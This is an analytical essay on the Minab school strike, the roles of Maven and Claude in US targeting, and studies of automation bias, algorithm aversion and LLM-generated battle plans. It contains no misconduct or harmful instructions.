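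Officers still had ways to catch the mistake before the strike. The software they use to develop targets contained automated warnings that intelligence was out of date. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings of this kind for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Turkish outlet Harici, citing the same CNN report, adds that a senior officer had to approve each target before it joined the strike list. Two of the sources said that senior commanders' decision to disregard the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

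American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command began vetting this building. The officer who gave final approval for the target has not been publicly named.

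Fewer people were available to object on behalf of civilians. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026). Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm fell from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

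### What is known about the part of Maven and Claude

Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, argued in the Guardian in March that people had blamed the wrong software. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that he considers Maven and the officials behind it much more responsible than Claude. Baker wrote that some people had failed to update a database and others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

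Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders sift data in seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. Central Command cited the inquiry in declining to discuss whether AI had a role in Minab. But officials speaking anonymously told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to ordinary human failure in wartime.

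Baker and these officials agree that the failure began with a person neglecting a record and that the language model was probably not the cause. The officials blame individuals for the missing check, whereas Baker holds that the people who designed the process to run so fast share the blame for what it let through.

The Bloomberg investigation, published in September, partly supports Baker's view. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Personnel had used Maven to cut hours of work on proposed target lists to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The headline in Erfan's partisan newsletter, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates this, because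 the officials described AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has published no findings.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people missed. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version had a fault, since companies often add safeguards after accidents their products did not cause.

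CNN's sources describe commanders ignoring automated warnings about old data, while Bloomberg's describe staff waiting for an alarm from Maven that never came. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the target database but not in Maven, so Maven's users never saw them. If the warnings did reach those users, the problem was that commanders overrode the warnings, and a new alert would not have helped much.

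It is also unknown whether Maven identified the school as a target. The Washington Post says in general terms that Maven identified the targets for the campaign, but a former senior defence official told the paper that the site had probably been on a list long before. Albergotti adds that the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was a fixed site that people would have selected in advance. The public evidence does not show whether Claude ever summarised a document about the building. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes from the reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered version of Maven.

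The military is not excused if human error was the cause. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to do so. Commanders must take these precautions whether they receive the outdated intelligence through Maven or on paper.

### The state of the investigation

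Within a week of the strike, military staff had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Months later, commanders had still not ordered the third stage, a standard intelligence review that would help explain what happened.

An officer from outside Central Command led the formal inquiry. Lawmakers say that the officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In May, Cooper told Congress the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In June, President Donald Trump said he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American.

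On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the investigation's findings within a week. A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was continuing. On 24 July Senator Tim Kaine sent narrower questions, with answers due by 14 August. He asked what formal procedure an analyst can use to report a concern about a target, and how that target is then reviewed again (Office of Sen. Tim Kaine, 2026). In September the Pentagon still said the incident was under investigation, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

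Democratic senators wrote again that September, this time about AI errors in military operations generally. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes their concern that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. The senators were requesting an investigation, so their letter is not itself evidence that such errors occurred. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress the same month that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions.

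### What a test would have to include

If every model in Maven had passed its tests before the war, and planners had used all of them on the Minab site, the result would still have been a recommendation to bomb a school, because the file listed the building as a naval facility. An accurate summary by a language model would have repeated that error. The ranking software would have placed the building high on the list because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority, and the software that matches weapons to targets would have picked a missile suited to a two-storey building. All of these outputs would have been correct for the data supplied.

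The collateral damage estimate would also fail because, as with the wholesaler's truck, it would leave out the people at the target itself, in this case everyone inside the school.

Testing the models alone would not reveal this, because testers score a model against examples whose labels they have already verified. They learn how often the model is right when the record is correct, but a commander needs to know how often the target itself is correct. Suppose a share *r* of the records is correct, the model handles correct records accurately in a share *a* of cases, and a false record always leads to a false output. The share of correct targets is then *r* × *a*.

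If 95 per cent of the records were accurate and the model were 98 per cent accurate (both figures are invented), about 93 per cent of targets would be correct. On a list of 1,000, about 69 would be wrong, with 50 due to the records and 19 due to the model. Halving the model's error rate would reduce the total to about 60, while halving the share of false records would reduce it to about 45 without changing the model's test results.

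Testers could measure the quality of the records by drawing a random sample of entries from the live database and asking analysts to describe each site from current images and public sources, without seeing the existing label. An old entry may still be accurate, since a naval base may stay the same for 20 years, so testers should note both the age of each entry and whether it still holds. They could then tell a commander how quickly entries become inaccurate and how old an entry can be before someone must check it again. Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its first years, told The Washington Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data is "your biggest challenge".

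The process for updating records needs its own test. An analyst could enter a correction for a practice site, as an analyst did for the real site in 2019, while testers measure how long the target list takes to change. For the school in Minab, the correction had not reached the target list after six years. This test requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it would have shown that the two systems were not linked.

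The checks before a strike are harder to test because they depend on how people behave under pressure. In an exercise at wartime speed, testers could add a few schools and clinics, mislabeled as military sites, to the target list and count how many are still on it at final approval. They would also need to watch how officers respond to warnings. A warning that appears whenever an entry is too old would pass developmental testing, but operational testing might show that commanders click past it.

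Commanders may have an understandable reason to strike flagged targets without checking them. If 400 of 1,000 targets carried a warning about old data, checking them all at half an hour each would take 200 hours, or a ten-hour day for 20 analysts, even if only ten of the 400 were false targets. The commander could strike the other 600 at once and hold back the 400 until the next day. That delay may matter little for a fixed building, but it could lose the whole benefit of surprise against missiles or boats that the enemy will move after the first explosion. It would be better to settle this choice before a war than to leave it to an officer in the first hours.

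An operational test should also establish what users think the software does. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some people at Central Command thought Maven was checking the intelligence, while Palantir regarded this as someone else's job. A user who leaves an old entry unchecked because they think Maven is checking it makes an error of omission. Palantir's new checking function could make such errors more common, so it also needs testing with its users.

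Kane and Chaudhry ask whether the Pentagon can evaluate systems before deploying them. Minab shows that evaluating the model alone is not enough. The system to be tested also includes a database from the 1980s, an analyst's tool that was not connected to it, and an optional vetting step, all of which can change after the model has passed its tests.

### Could it have happened without AI?

The New York Times compares Minab to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, and the two cases are closely similar. The CIA used outdated maps and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. As with Minab, military planners assumed that someone else had checked the site, which in 1999 was the CIA. The air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because the agency's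 workforce was "spread thin".

Albergotti, whose sources include former military officials, goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and might have prevented it. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Reviewers would normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any anomaly for this kind of analysis, but without an older image to compare, they had little reason to suspect one. Some targeting experts also want each target checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps.

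This is a good argument against the claim that AI created the error. It also supports using more software, specifically to look for reasons not to strike. Such a tool still needs testing, since a school may be missing from an online map, and an enemy could add false schools to protect its bases.

But the argument leaves out the number of targets. Suppose one target in 500 is a civilian site that gets past every check. A campaign of 50 targets would then have about a one in ten chance of hitting such a site, while a campaign of 1,000 would hit two on average. If reviewers also catch fewer mistakes at the faster pace, the expected number would be higher still. Albergotti acknowledges that, in the worst case, automation could make deadly errors at scale, even if it is more precise than people.

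It is uncertain how much of the pace was due to Maven. Political and military leaders ordered an extensive assault, and they might have ordered one without the software, with a larger staff or less thorough checks. The United States had also let its targeting workforce decline. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counter-terrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. With so few specialists, the military might have failed to identify the school even in a slower campaign.

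The military's own records should show when the school building entered the strike list, whether a person or a program put it there, which warnings appeared and on whose screen, and how long the approving officer had the file open. Investigators could also check the other first-day targets whose entries were equally old and count how many turned out to be false. That would give an error rate for the process that led to the strike, which a study of the school alone cannot provide.

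## Two accidents and four experiments on trust in machine advice

Some staff at Central Command reportedly relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. Accidents with two older American air defence systems show that people can trust a machine too little as well as too much. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people, after its crew overrode data that correctly showed a civilian airliner. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating the Patriot missile system accepted false classifications and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

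Researchers have since tried to measure both kinds of error in experiments. Members of the public often gave up a correct answer when a machine advised a different one, and American cadets did so less often. Australian cadets paid little attention to the machine's advice, and Israeli military personnel trusted the machine less than they trusted human officers. None of the experiments recreated the situation that worries critics most, in which a tired officer approves hundreds of recommendations from a system that is nearly always right.

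### Aegis and Patriot

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's air defence system, which does much the same job as the Army's Patriot. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares their settings, which are nearly identical. At the lowest setting, a person labels each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile, using its position, its speed and its reply to an electronic identification signal. At the second, the software assigns the label. At the third, which works much like decision support, the software also picks out threats and prompts a person to fire. At the highest, the system fires on its own unless someone stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

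Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew little time to decide. Training relied on rote drills more than on judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, though, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, which required a soldier's approval, and a soldier approved engaging a wrongly identified track. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission.

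The Navy gave more of the work to its sailors. On Aegis, several qualified people help identify a single track, even when the software could do it for them. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the identification equipment might be faulty, but it also told them that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Distrust of the machine therefore did not necessarily make a crew slower to fire.

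The crew of the Vincennes was under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

Whether this was algorithm aversion is debatable. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, write that the crew rejected the system's output, while Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say the crew did not seem to recognise the information. A crew that sees the correct data but disbelieves it may need training in when to trust the system, whereas a clearer display would probably do more good if the crew never took in the data.

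The comparison cannot show that either service's approach caused its accident. The accidents happened 15 years apart and involved different threats, and nobody has compared them with the number of accidents each approach prevented. But they do show that two simple remedies are not enough. Requiring a person's approval did not save the aircraft that Patriot shot down, and a crew trained to rely on its own judgement still shot down an airliner.

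### Nine thousand people and an aircraft puzzle

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and several American allies in Europe and Asia. Participants used a guide to the features of a pictured aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

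After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants answered, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

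People changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn examined how this rate varied with a person's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

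The best-informed people switched least, even less than the beginners. The switching rates alone do not show whether they were better calibrated or more stubborn, but an appendix gives some evidence for calibration. Among people who had done poorly in practice, nearly 70 per cent of the switches by those with the most AI background led from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with about half of the switches by those with the least.

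The task was also very hard for the public. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one described as well tested, so changing an answer does not by itself indicate bias.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course and received a tiny amount of course credit for taking part.

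In the results tables, the public switched after 23 per cent of recommendations and the cadets after 14 per cent. The text of the paper gives lower rates of 11.6 and 6.5 per cent, apparently calculated differently. Switching can be right or wrong, so the rate of following wrong advice is more useful. Kahn and colleagues measured this on the easier trials, where participants could check the aircraft against the guide. They report that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent.

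Those percentages seem to count every easy trial with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. In a separate analysis restricted to wrong advice, the rates are about twice as high, at 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. The difference between the groups remains after allowing for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI.

Even these rates may understate how often advice misled people, because someone whose first answer matched the wrong advice had no correct answer to give up. In the practice trials, the public was right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent. If their first answers on the easy trials were as accurate as in practice, the public gave up about 35 per cent of their correct answers after wrong advice, and the cadets about 10 per cent. This estimate is rough because the practice trials had no time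 limit, but it suggests that the gap between the groups is wider than the published figures show.

The cadets' result is based on few cases. On average, each cadet saw about one wrong AI recommendation on an easy trial, and cadets followed these recommendations 20 times in all. The 95 per cent interval around their 8.3 per cent runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion of about 45 per cent in both groups and conclude that military education had not reduced it. This figure is hard to accept as a measure of distrust, because they counted any failure to switch after correct advice as aversion. Among the public, that gives 718 cases in 1,592 trials. If the advice was correct in about half of those trials, people would have rejected it nine times out of ten. Most of them had probably already given the right answer and so had no reason to switch. Kahn and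 colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own first answer.

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 per cent when its testing was described as unfinished. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-placed trust, but in the experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and neither would an officer in the field who was told only that a system had passed its tests.

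### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. Shereshevsky worked with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. According to the abstract, reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

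Participants judged proposed strikes for which the intelligence came from either AI or human analysts. The University of Haifa research plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether officers would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer people because of doubts about AI's limits and about who would be accountable. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, especially when expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias.

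When participants received more detailed information, the difference between the two sources disappeared, and the researchers say that people evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. In a summary under Schneier's post, a reader describes the added detail as three items of source data and says approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and people with stronger feelings of vengeance towards the adversary.

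The comparison between AI and human officers does not show how much trust either deserved. Suppose half the strikes proposed by each are mistakes, and participants approve 80 per cent of the officers' proposals and 70 per cent of the software's. Participants are more averse to software than to people, but they approve far too many strikes from both. The lower approval rate for software is algorithm aversion in the full sense only if its recommendations deserved more approval than they got.

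### Australian cadets with a gun sight

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put 81 Australian officer cadets in control of a simulated gun. The cadets were protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out.

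In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels that imitated those of an object-recognition program. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they showed darker, blurred footage to another 27 cadets.

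The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. With clear footage, cadets made the correct decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. With blurred footage, they did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, probably by chance. Most cadets remained confident in their decisions even when those decisions were wrong.

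A null result from so few people doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. If each kind of label appeared equally often, the clear-footage comparison involved about 216 decisions per kind. The estimated difference between correct and wrong labels would then be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and slightly more because each cadet made several decisions. Correct labels could therefore have improved decisions by as much as ten points undetected. With blurred footage, where cadets more often said that the labels had affected them, the uncertainty is about 12 points.

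One conclusion in the Australian paper appears to be mistaken. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say that cadets hesitated to shoot. They base this on the results with clear footage, where 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct when the right action was to hold fire, against 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot. Their statistical model suggests the opposite. In its base case for the first series, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the person held a rifle and 32 per cent when the person held a camera. With blurred footage, the figure for the camera fell to 20 per cent.

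The figures are consistent if 96.1 per cent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right and 68.9 per cent is the share of shots that were right. On that reading, the cadets seldom missed a threat but often shot someone carrying a camera. The camera had an unusual shape, and a correct label might have prevented some of those shots, but the researchers found no significant benefit from correct labels.

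### Deference to wrong advice

The four studies measured different things, and only two directly compared decisions made with right and wrong machine advice in their main results.

| Study | Main outcome | Evidence on deference to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Whether people changed their answer | An appendix on whether switches led to right or wrong answers |
| Kahn and colleagues | Whether people changed their answer, and whether the new answer was wrong | 18.2 per cent of the public and 8.3 per cent of cadets followed wrong AI advice |
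| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether people approved a strike | A comparison of approvals by source, which does not give a rate of mistaken approvals |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Whether the decision to shoot was correct | No significant effect of wrong labels |

In both aircraft experiments and the Australian one, the machine was right only about half the time. Such advice is worthless in a choice between two options, and anyone who knew its accuracy should have ignored it. The Australian cadets may have come close to knowing how inaccurate the labels were. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same research, that the briefing warned participants that labels could be wrong. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed.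 This was sensible when the labels were wrong half the time, but it is little evidence of how the cadets would treat labels that were right 95 per cent of the time.

### From a dozen decisions to hundreds a day

The participants had advantages that a targeting officer may lack. In the aircraft task they gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so they had a judgement to defend. An officer working through a list from Maven or Lavender sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one. The Australian cadets could see the rifle or camera for themselves, but nobody can tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group.

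The experiments were also short, with ten aircraft or a dozen clips, and nobody died from a wrong answer. RUSI attributes the hurried checks reported from Gaza to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official said that after about two weeks of any conflict, a force has worked through its prepared list of targets and starts demanding new ones. A survey cannot reproduce that pressure, and people who know researchers are watching may be more careful than usual.

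None of the four studies tested errors of omission either. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes how AI can determine which options reach a commander before anyone weighs the alternatives. A commander who is sceptical of every recommendation can still miss a building that the software left out.

Lyell and Coiera found that consistently accurate automation makes automation bias more common. Kahn and colleagues attribute this mainly to human factors and training, but good training might not be enough. In an invented example, an officer receives 300 recommendations a day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking all of them would take 50 hours, so the officer can check only some. If 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, the officer finds a mistake on average every 100 minutes of checking, compared with almost every 17 hours if 1 per cent are wrong. An officer who checks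 for two days and finds nothing will probably start to check less.

The Australian cadets lost trust after seeing a mistake, but users of an accurate system rarely see one. In targeting, users may not notice the mistakes that do occur, because an officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never learn who was in it.

A more accurate system can still be safer even if reviewers catch fewer of its errors. If software is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches half the errors, 5 recommendations in 100 are wrong after review. If the software is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, 2 in 100 are wrong even if the reviewer catches none.

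Suppose conditions then change, because the enemy adopts new vehicles or civilians start to move in new ways, and the software's error rate returns to 10 per cent. If the reviewer has stopped looking, all 10 errors in 100 get through, twice as many as with the original software. People would be relying on the reviewer to notice the change when the reviewer was least likely to notice it.

### The dispute over automation bias

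Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations. He argues that this work overlooks algorithm aversion, which research in other fields has found in high-risk decisions, and that the assumption could become conventional wisdom simply through repetition. Dobos and colleagues similarly argue that people who expect AI to make soldiers more ethical and people who expect it to make them less ethical all assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

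Kahn and colleagues add that over-reliance can come from an organisation's procedures rather than an operator's psychology. If an organisation instructs staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, it is responsible for the over-reliance. Patriot crews, for example, learned from official guidance and training to react quickly and trust the system.

People concerned about automation bias can also cite Patriot. Whatever made the crews defer, they confirmed false tracks, and allied airmen died. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that speed and system error, as well as cognitive bias, can distort human oversight. Their concern would remain even if experiments showed that most soldiers begin with a healthy distrust of AI. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*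 argues that AI moves elements of judgement deeper into the system, and a survey about approving a finished recommendation would not detect this.

The two sides disagree most clearly about the effect of high stakes. Shereshevsky expects people to be more reluctant to rely on a machine when lives are at risk. Dobos and colleagues describe a reason to expect the opposite, which they call moral buffering. A person who follows a machine's advice can share the blame with the machine and whoever authorised its use. Deferring therefore offers some protection from guilt, and that protection matters more when the outcome could be terrible.

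*Black Box Warfare* supports Shereshevsky on this point, since aversion was strongest where expected civilian harm was high. But the experiment was a weak test of moral buffering, because the civilians were hypothetical and respondents had no need of protection from guilt. The 20-second approvals reported from Gaza don't settle the matter either, because an officer may approve quickly out of trust in the software, on orders from a superior or from exhaustion.

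On present evidence, the critics are right that automation bias is not a fixed trait of military personnel. The cadets resisted wrong advice far more often than they followed it, and the Israeli personnel preferred human sources. However, the defenders mainly worry about what happens when a system has worked reliably for weeks and its users are under pressure for more targets, and no experiment with ten or twelve decisions can rule out that concern.

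### Evidence on training and interfaces

The main evidence for training is the difference between West Point cadets and the public. Cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy has built AI into its courses. But Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to receive this training, and they say they cannot prove it caused the difference. The cadets may have differed from the start, because the academy selects its students. They also all attended one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known.

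The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that short courses could do harm. If a little knowledge makes people rely on AI more, an afternoon's introduction to a new targeting system could increase errors among staff who previously knew nothing about it. This is still a hypothesis, because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. An armed force could test it cheaply.

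An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, together with procedures that encourage critical use. It says the Israeli military already uses such procedures, but gives no measurement of their effect. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, and possibly requalification after a system changes. This might help, because in their cases users' misunderstandings, some of them after an upgrade, contributed to several accidents.

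The Israeli experiments provide stronger evidence on explanations, but that evidence concerns willingness to approve recommendations. In a hypothetical case, officers approve 70 per cent of correct recommendations and 50 per cent of wrong ones without an explanation, and 85 and 65 per cent with one. Their aversion has fallen, but they are no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 recommended targets were wrong, mistaken approvals would rise from 50 to 65. An explanation helps to prevent errors only if it raises approval of correct recommendations more than approval of wrong ones.

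Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people with little background in AI. The most effective designs got users to question the output and verify it independently. If a system like Lavender lists a man and explains that he often changes his phone, the officer learns the reason for his score but gets no independent evidence that he is a fighter. Nor does the officer learn how many other people who often change phones are not fighters.

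More warnings are not an obvious solution either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later the American road safety regulator began investigating the updated system. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, a rush of alarms made it harder for its trained pilots to understand that the plane had stalled.

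Asking officers to record their own assessment before they see the machine's is promising because it would force some independent judgement. The aircraft experiments always used this order, so they cannot show whether it reduces errors. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to see either the evidence or the recommendation first, giving them several hundred cases over a few days, and including a small number of wrong targets.

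## Language models that propose courses of action

In the aircraft experiments and the Australian one, the machine's advice was a label. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write a whole plan. A plan contains dozens of claims about terrain, weapons and the enemy, and usually a forecast that it will work. Testers can check many of the claims against records, but checking the forecast is much harder.

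### From a situation report to ranked plans

In a hypothetical case, a brigade has to cross a river by 6 a.m., and an enemy air defence battery has just moved into the town beside the only bridge. A staff officer pastes the situation report into a planning tool. The tool adds the commander's intent, a list of available units and weapons, and pages of doctrine, then instructs a language model to write several plans in a fixed format. COA-GPT, from 2024, was an early system of this kind. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), it accepted mission details as text or images and produced courses of action within seconds. Its developers supplied doctrine and expert knowledge in the model's instructions, so they did not have to retrain it.

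The model writes each plan a word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. The choice is usually partly random, so a second run gives different plans. One plan might be to destroy the battery with rockets and use the bridge, another to jam the battery's radar, and a third to send the brigade to a ford 15 kilometres downstream.

The tool then has to rank the plans. Developers can have the same model score each plan against the commander's criteria, or they can run the plans through a simulation. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) points to research on analysing plans automatically in wargames. For the river crossing, the screen lists the rocket strike first and labels it "80 per cent likely to succeed".

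An officer who is told that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of success cannot tell from the number alone how it was produced. If a simulation ran the plan 1,000 times and it worked 800 times, the figure is only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions about the enemy. If the language model wrote the number itself, it may not be based on any count of successes.

### Why a plan is harder to mark than a photograph

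Testers can give an image-recognition model 1,000 photographs of vehicles that someone has already identified. If it gets 80 per cent right, the sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Testers have no such answer key for the river crossing. Two experienced officers might choose different routes for good reasons, and the brigade will cross only once. Even a successful crossing is weak evidence that the plan was good, since a poor plan can work if the enemy battery has run out of missiles.

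Combat records would be of limited help in checking the tool's estimates of success. Suppose a force carries out 20 plans that the tool gave an 80 per cent chance of success, and 16 succeed. The observed rate matches the estimate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 62 to 98 per cent. The 20 operations would also differ in terrain and opponent, and the records would not show how rejected plans would have turned out.

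Some parts of a plan are easier to test than others. Software can check whether rockets can reach their target and whether vehicles have enough fuel for the route, and experienced officers can judge whether the timing makes sense. The main American trials have therefore measured whether plans could be carried out, which is a lower standard than whether they would succeed.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

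In 2025 the United States Air Force held three two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each covered one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force said decisions came seven times faster in the first experiment, with no increase in mistakes.

In the second trial, in July, six companies and an Air Force team wrote software to choose a weapon for an identified target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, gave a lower figure, sixteen times faster, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions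 during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He said the software made errors at a similar rate to people.

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, acknowledged that some of the software's plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer could easily miss this error, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target are all real, and the flaw is apparent only to someone who considers the weather.

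Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Someone checking 6,000 solutions in the same time would have 0.6 seconds for each. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. Since nobody could read them all, the overall validity rate would matter less than the validity of the few solutions ranked highest.

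The third trial, in September 2025, covered full courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. In the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

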